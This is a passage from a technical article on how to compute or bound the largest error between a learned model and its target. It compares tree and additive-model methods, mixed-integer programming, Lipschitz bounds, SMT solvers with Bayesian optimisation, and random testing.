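| 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The largest deviation is 0.6, and it occurs at every input between 0.5 and 0.7. This is an upper limit as well as a lower one, because the three comparisons cover the whole domain. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each need at most a million comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly, and the number of inputs has little effect on the time.

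The highest possible output of an additive model is the sum of the highest points of its curves, provided that the domain allows every combination of input values. The user can therefore search the curves one at a time. For example, if three curves range from 0 to 0.2, from 0.1 to 0.4 and from −0.1 to 0.3, the model's output ranges from 0 to 0.9. If the reference is always 0.4, the largest deviation is 0.5.

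When the reference is a decision tree, the user repeats this calculation in each of its leaves. With seven inputs and 100 possible values for each, a leaf takes at most 700 evaluations, compared with 10¹⁴ for trying every combination. If both models are additive, so is their difference, and the same method works. For two logistic regression models, it works only if the user measures the deviation in log-odds, because their probabilities are not additive.

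Random forests and other *tree ensembles* are harder. They combine the outputs of many trees, so the user has to consider every set of overlapping leaves that takes one leaf from each tree. A hundred trees with ten leaves each have up to 10¹⁰⁰ such sets. Wei and colleagues build the sets one leaf at a time and calculate how large the error could be once each unfinished set is complete.

Suppose a forest averages the probabilities from three trees, and the reference gives 0.2. The algorithm has chosen a leaf with the value 0.3 from one tree, and the highest value still available from each of the other two is 0.6. The average cannot exceed 0.5, so the deviation cannot exceed 0.3. If the algorithm has already found a complete set with a deviation of 0.4, it can skip every set that starts with this leaf.

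A complete set gives a deviation that actually occurs, so it sets a lower limit on the maximum. The largest deviation that any unfinished set could reach gives an upper limit. The user can therefore stop at any time and report both limits, as Wei and colleagues did after two hours. On US census data, their upper limit fell as they added trees to the forest, perhaps because averaging more trees makes the output smoother. On data from the lender Lending Club, the upper limit stayed at about 0.7. Complete sets were harder to find in larger forests, so their lower limits were less informative.

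All these calculations depend on knowing where each model's output can change. If a user can only query the two models, Wei and colleagues find no improvement on standard results for black-box search. Inspecting only one of them does not help in general either, because the other's output could jump anywhere. The metallurgist is in this position, because the alloy network's weights are available but the simulator is proprietary.

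Between these extremes, the user may know only that both models are smooth within a modest number of pieces. This improves the regret bound, but the bound still shrinks slowly as queries are added. With seven inputs and a limited slope in each piece, it is proportional to (π/q)^(1/9), where π is the number of overlapping pieces and q is the number of queries, so halving it takes 512 times as many queries.

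### What the largest deviations revealed

Wei and colleagues also looked at the inputs that produced the largest deviations. In each of their three main examples, the reference was a decision tree with eight leaves and the new model was additive.

One pair of models used census data to predict whether a person had a high income. Once the search domain was large enough, the largest deviations occurred among people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. The new model's curve for capital losses dips in that range, which lowers the predicted chance of a high income. People who report such losses usually have high incomes, so the dip is probably an artefact of the training data. Plotting the curve could also have revealed the dip, but the calculation found it automatically.

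The other two examples used US mortgage applications from 2018. The new model's predictions exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants whose debt payments took more than 52% of their income. The tree gave them a low probability of approval, while the new model gave them a much higher one, largely because they had requested preapproval. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might agree with the tree, since a request for preapproval does not make a heavy debt burden safe.

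The largest deviation in the other direction occurred in a leaf where the tree gave every applicant the same approval probability, 0.652. The new model gave a far lower probability to the weakest applicants in that leaf, who had incomes of at most $28,500, debt payments at 52% of income and loans slightly larger than the value of the property. An expert might well prefer the new model's prediction, because the tree gives them the same probability as much stronger applicants.

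An exact maximum shows where two models disagree most, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide which model is wrong. For this reason, Wei and colleagues advise against choosing models by maximum deviation alone. A large maximum deviation can still serve as a warning. In their census tests, some of the more complex models had larger maximum deviations than simpler ones without being any more accurate.

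### Exact limits for neural networks

Wei and colleagues left neural networks to future work, but control engineers have computed exact worst-case errors for small ones. The engineers used *mixed-integer programming*, which finds the best solution to a set of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. It suits networks made of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit has a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. When all these variables are fixed, the network is a linear function.

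A network with 60 such units has up to 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, on-off patterns. To avoid checking each one, the solver fixes some units, calculates an upper limit on the error for all patterns that share those settings, and discards the whole group if the limit is below an error it has already found.

The target also has to be written as constraints. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) used a control law for a system with four state variables. The law was defined by an optimisation problem whose solution they could write as constraints. They trained 100 networks with six layers of ten units and 100 with a single layer of 60, and gave the solver an hour for each network.

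The solver finished for 63 to 73 of the deep networks and 19 to 25 of the wide ones, depending on how tightly Sosnin and Tsay had limited each unit's range beforehand. On the problems that every version solved, it took an average of 15 to 21 minutes for deep networks and 30 to 45 for wide ones. Most of the difficulty seemed to come from the control law, since calculating tighter ranges for the network's units took little time and helped only moderately.

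The alloy network has 50 hidden units, so its size might be manageable if they were of this type. The obstacle is again that the metallurgist cannot write the simulator as constraints. Even when the physical laws are known, the exact problem can be too hard to solve. According to *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), adding the nonlinear physics of a power grid often makes it intractable.

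### Using a limit on steepness

A user who cannot inspect the target may still know how quickly it can change. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose the user queries a grid of inputs so that every point in the domain lies within a distance ρ of a query. This distance is the *covering radius*, and

largest deviation ≤ largest deviation on the grid + Lρ

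For cubic cells of width w with a query at the centre of each, the farthest points are the corners, so ρ = w√d/2 for d inputs. If every input runs from 0 to 1, L is 2 and w is 0.1, the figures are:

| Inputs | Queries | Covering radius | Amount added to the grid maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.087 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 0.132 | 0.26 |

At one minute per query, the seven-input grid would take 19 years. Reducing the added amount to 0.1 would require 27 cells in each direction, or about 10¹⁰ queries.

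A larger tolerance greatly reduces the number of queries needed. If the tolerance is 0.5 and every deviation on the grid is close to zero, six cells in each direction are enough, because they add only 0.44 to the upper limit on the error. That grid takes about 280,000 queries, which would run in roughly six months on one computer or two days on a hundred.

The queries do not have to form an even grid. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, analyse a search that concentrates on the parts of the domain where a large value is still possible:

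1. Divide the domain into cells and query the centre of each.
2. Give each cell an upper limit, equal to the value at its centre plus L times the distance to its farthest point.
3. Split the cell with the highest limit into smaller cells and query their centres.
4. Subtract the largest value found so far from the highest limit. The result is a certificate, a proven bound on how much the search could still be missing.
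5. Return to step 3 until the certificate is small enough.

The search leaves large cells alone where the deviation is far below its maximum. The number of queries needed for a certificate of ε is roughly proportional to

∫ dx / (f* − f(x) + ε)^d

where f* is the maximum. Bachoc and colleagues prove that no method with a valid certificate can do much better on any given function, as long as the L it uses is larger than the function's true constant.

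The formula implies that a tight certificate takes far more queries for a nearly perfect model, whose deviation is nearly flat, than for a model with a single pronounced bad region. If the deviation is the same everywhere, any single query finds the maximum, but certifying it takes on the order of (L/ε)^d queries, which is no better than a grid.

*Certified Multi-Fidelity Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2023) also proves that, when answers are inexact, the certificate cannot in general be smaller than the error allowed in the most accurate query. If the simulator's answers are guaranteed only to within 0.05, more queries cannot bring the certificate below 0.05.

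#### Where the constant comes from

The upper limit is valid only if L is, and L has to come from the formulas or the physics of the two functions because queries cannot establish it. Bemporad shows that if the deviation is the absolute difference between the target and the learned model, its constant is at most the sum of their constants.

That sum can be far too high. If a network copied a steep target perfectly, the error would be zero everywhere, yet the sum would be twice the target's constant. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) avoids this by using mixed-integer programming to compute the constant of the error itself, but this again requires an explicit formula for the target.

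Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025) show the size of the problem in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*. They trained two small networks to imitate a controller that balances a pendulum, using 350 evenly spaced combinations of angle and speed. The network trained to match only the controller's outputs had a Lipschitz constant of 384 and a largest training error of 3.2. Training the other to match the controller's slopes as well reduced these figures to 208 and 1.8.

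If the 350 points formed square cells, the covering radius would be about 0.19. Even the better network's constant would then add about 39 to the limit, and the controller's constant would add more. Reducing the 39 to 1 would take about 540,000 points. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is conservative and recommend using it mainly to guide training and data collection.

Bemporad's own error bounds depend on the global optimiser having found the true maximum error. Bemporad proves that, for Lipschitz functions, the optimiser will come within any chosen distance of the maximum after enough evaluations, but the theorem does not give the number required. The experiments stopped after at most 2,000 evaluations. For a pendulum model with three inputs, that is only about 13 values per input if they are spread evenly. Without a known Lipschitz constant L, the result is the largest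 error the search found, and a larger one may exist.

### Formal solvers guided by Bayesian optimisation

A *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver takes a formula with unknown numbers and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. To prove that a deviation never exceeds 0.5, the user asks the solver for an input where it does. If the solver proves that no such input exists, 0.5 is an upper limit.

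Such proofs can be very slow, so Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2021), in *Bayesian Optimisation with Formal Guarantees*, run Bayesian optimisation first and use the solver only if the search finds no input where the error exceeds the threshold. Repeating this with higher or lower thresholds narrows down the maximum to any chosen precision.

They applied the method to six neural networks that Intel used to model the signals between a chip and a peripheral device. They wanted settings that would stay good if shifted slightly, so each candidate had to pass a further test, in which the search and then the solver looked for a nearby setting that fell below the threshold. The guarantee therefore applies to the best value that holds throughout such a neighbourhood, and a narrow peak could rise above it. A user who wants to limit the largest deviation must leave out this stability requirement.

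The guarantee also covers only the formula that the solver receives. Brauße and colleagues gave the solver neural networks that imitate Intel hardware, so their results hold for the networks but not for the hardware. For a deviation search, the formula has to contain both the learned model and the target. If the metallurgist replaced the simulator with a second network, the solver could prove an upper limit on the difference between the two networks, but the second network's largest error against the simulator would still be unknown.

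Brauße and colleagues ran each of the six problems in four ways, with and without Bayesian optimisation in each of its two roles. Only 5 of the 24 runs finished within two days. All five used Bayesian optimisation to propose the candidates and took between 7 minutes and 2.3 hours.

The reported counts also show how far to trust a search that finds nothing. When Bayesian optimisation searched the whole domain for candidates, it failed to find one 72 times, and each time the solver then found a candidate it had missed. The task had become harder than an ordinary search because the algorithm penalised areas it had already ruled out. The search was much more reliable in the small neighbourhoods around candidates, where it found no counterexample 23 times and the solver confirmed every result.

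The solver did not prove in any of the 24 runs that no candidate existed. The five runs that finished did so by confirming a stable setting at a threshold of 1.00, the highest in the results. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the combination can find and confirm high values, but they do not show how long it takes to prove an upper limit.

Most such proofs also treat numbers as exact, whereas a deployed network rounds them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) deals with the rounded calculations themselves. One of its test problems is to check that a network with a single input stays within a chosen error of a known polynomial, but only over a small interval.

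A user without a formula for the target can still prove simpler properties of the learned model. *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) translates small networks that imitate physics simulators into exact formulas and checks whether the networks meet physical requirements over a continuous set of inputs. The metallurgist might use this method to prove that the alloy network never predicts a negative amount of a phase, although the predicted amounts could still be badly wrong.

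Another option is to check each prediction when it is used. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) computes error bounds for individual solutions to physical equations, whichever solver or network produced them. With a suitable mesh and training method, the bounds for one kind of network were narrower than the 1% target in all 12 tests inside its training range. The method requires the governing equations and gives no limit for unchecked inputs.

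### What random testing can prove

Random testing works for any model and target, however rough they are and however many inputs they have. The user fixes a tolerance, draws inputs independently from a stated distribution and counts how many exceed the tolerance. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that 400 inputs all pass is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.0075

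If all 400 inputs pass, the user can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.75%. For larger samples, 3 divided by the number of passes closely approximates the limit. If one of the 400 inputs fails, the limit rises to about 1.2%.

The rate applies to the distribution the inputs were drawn from. Uniform draws give an upper limit on the share of the domain where the model fails, and draws from real use give an upper limit on how often it will fail in practice. Neither limits the size of a failure, so an error in the remaining 0.75% could be just above the tolerance or a thousand times larger.

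In Roy and colleagues' simulated optical networks, none of 1,000 random devices had an error as large as the one found by targeted search. By a slightly stricter calculation, this limits the chance of drawing a device with an error that large to 0.37%. Yet the error found by the search was 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest among the 1,000.

They also tested a rule from nuclear safety analysis that uses the largest result among 59 random runs. With 95% confidence, that value is at least as high as 95% of all possible results, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. For two quantities in a heat exchanger, the search exceeded this value in all 39 networks tested. In 11 of the networks, the search found a device with an error above 1% in mean pressure, while none of the 1,000 random devices had an error that large. The rule is correct, but it gives a limit on the 95th percentile, which people can easily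 mistake for a limit on the worst case.

Inputs chosen by a search cannot replace the random ones in this calculation. If a model failed in 10% of the domain and the search, guided by a poor surrogate, placed all 400 queries outside that region, the formula would still give a limit of 0.75%.

A user with 400 queries could test 300 random inputs, then spend the other 100 on a search. If all 300 pass, they put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, and the search can use their results as its starting data. The bound requires independent random draws, so a Latin hypercube or Sobol sequence would not provide it.

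### The methods compared

| Method | What the user needs | What it proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two decision trees | Full description of both | The exact largest deviation | At most one comparison per pair of leaves |
| Maximising an additive model curve by curve | Full description of both, with a tree or additive reference | The exact largest deviation | Grows in proportion to the number of inputs |
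| Bounding a tree ensemble | Full description of both, with a tree as reference | A lower and an upper limit | Exact answer may be out of reach; Wei and colleagues stopped after two hours |
| Mixed-integer programming | A ReLU network and a target written as constraints | The exact largest error, if the solver finishes | Often more than an hour for 60 units |
| Lipschitz covering | A proven limit on the deviation's steepness | An upper limit | 10⁷ queries to come within 0.26 with seven inputs and L = 2 |
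| SMT solver with Bayesian optimisation | An explicit formula for the deviation | An upper limit for that formula only | 19 of 24 test runs unfinished after two days |
| Random testing | Independent draws and a fixed tolerance | A limit on the failure rate, with stated confidence, but none on the size of a failure | 400 passes for a limit of 0.75% |
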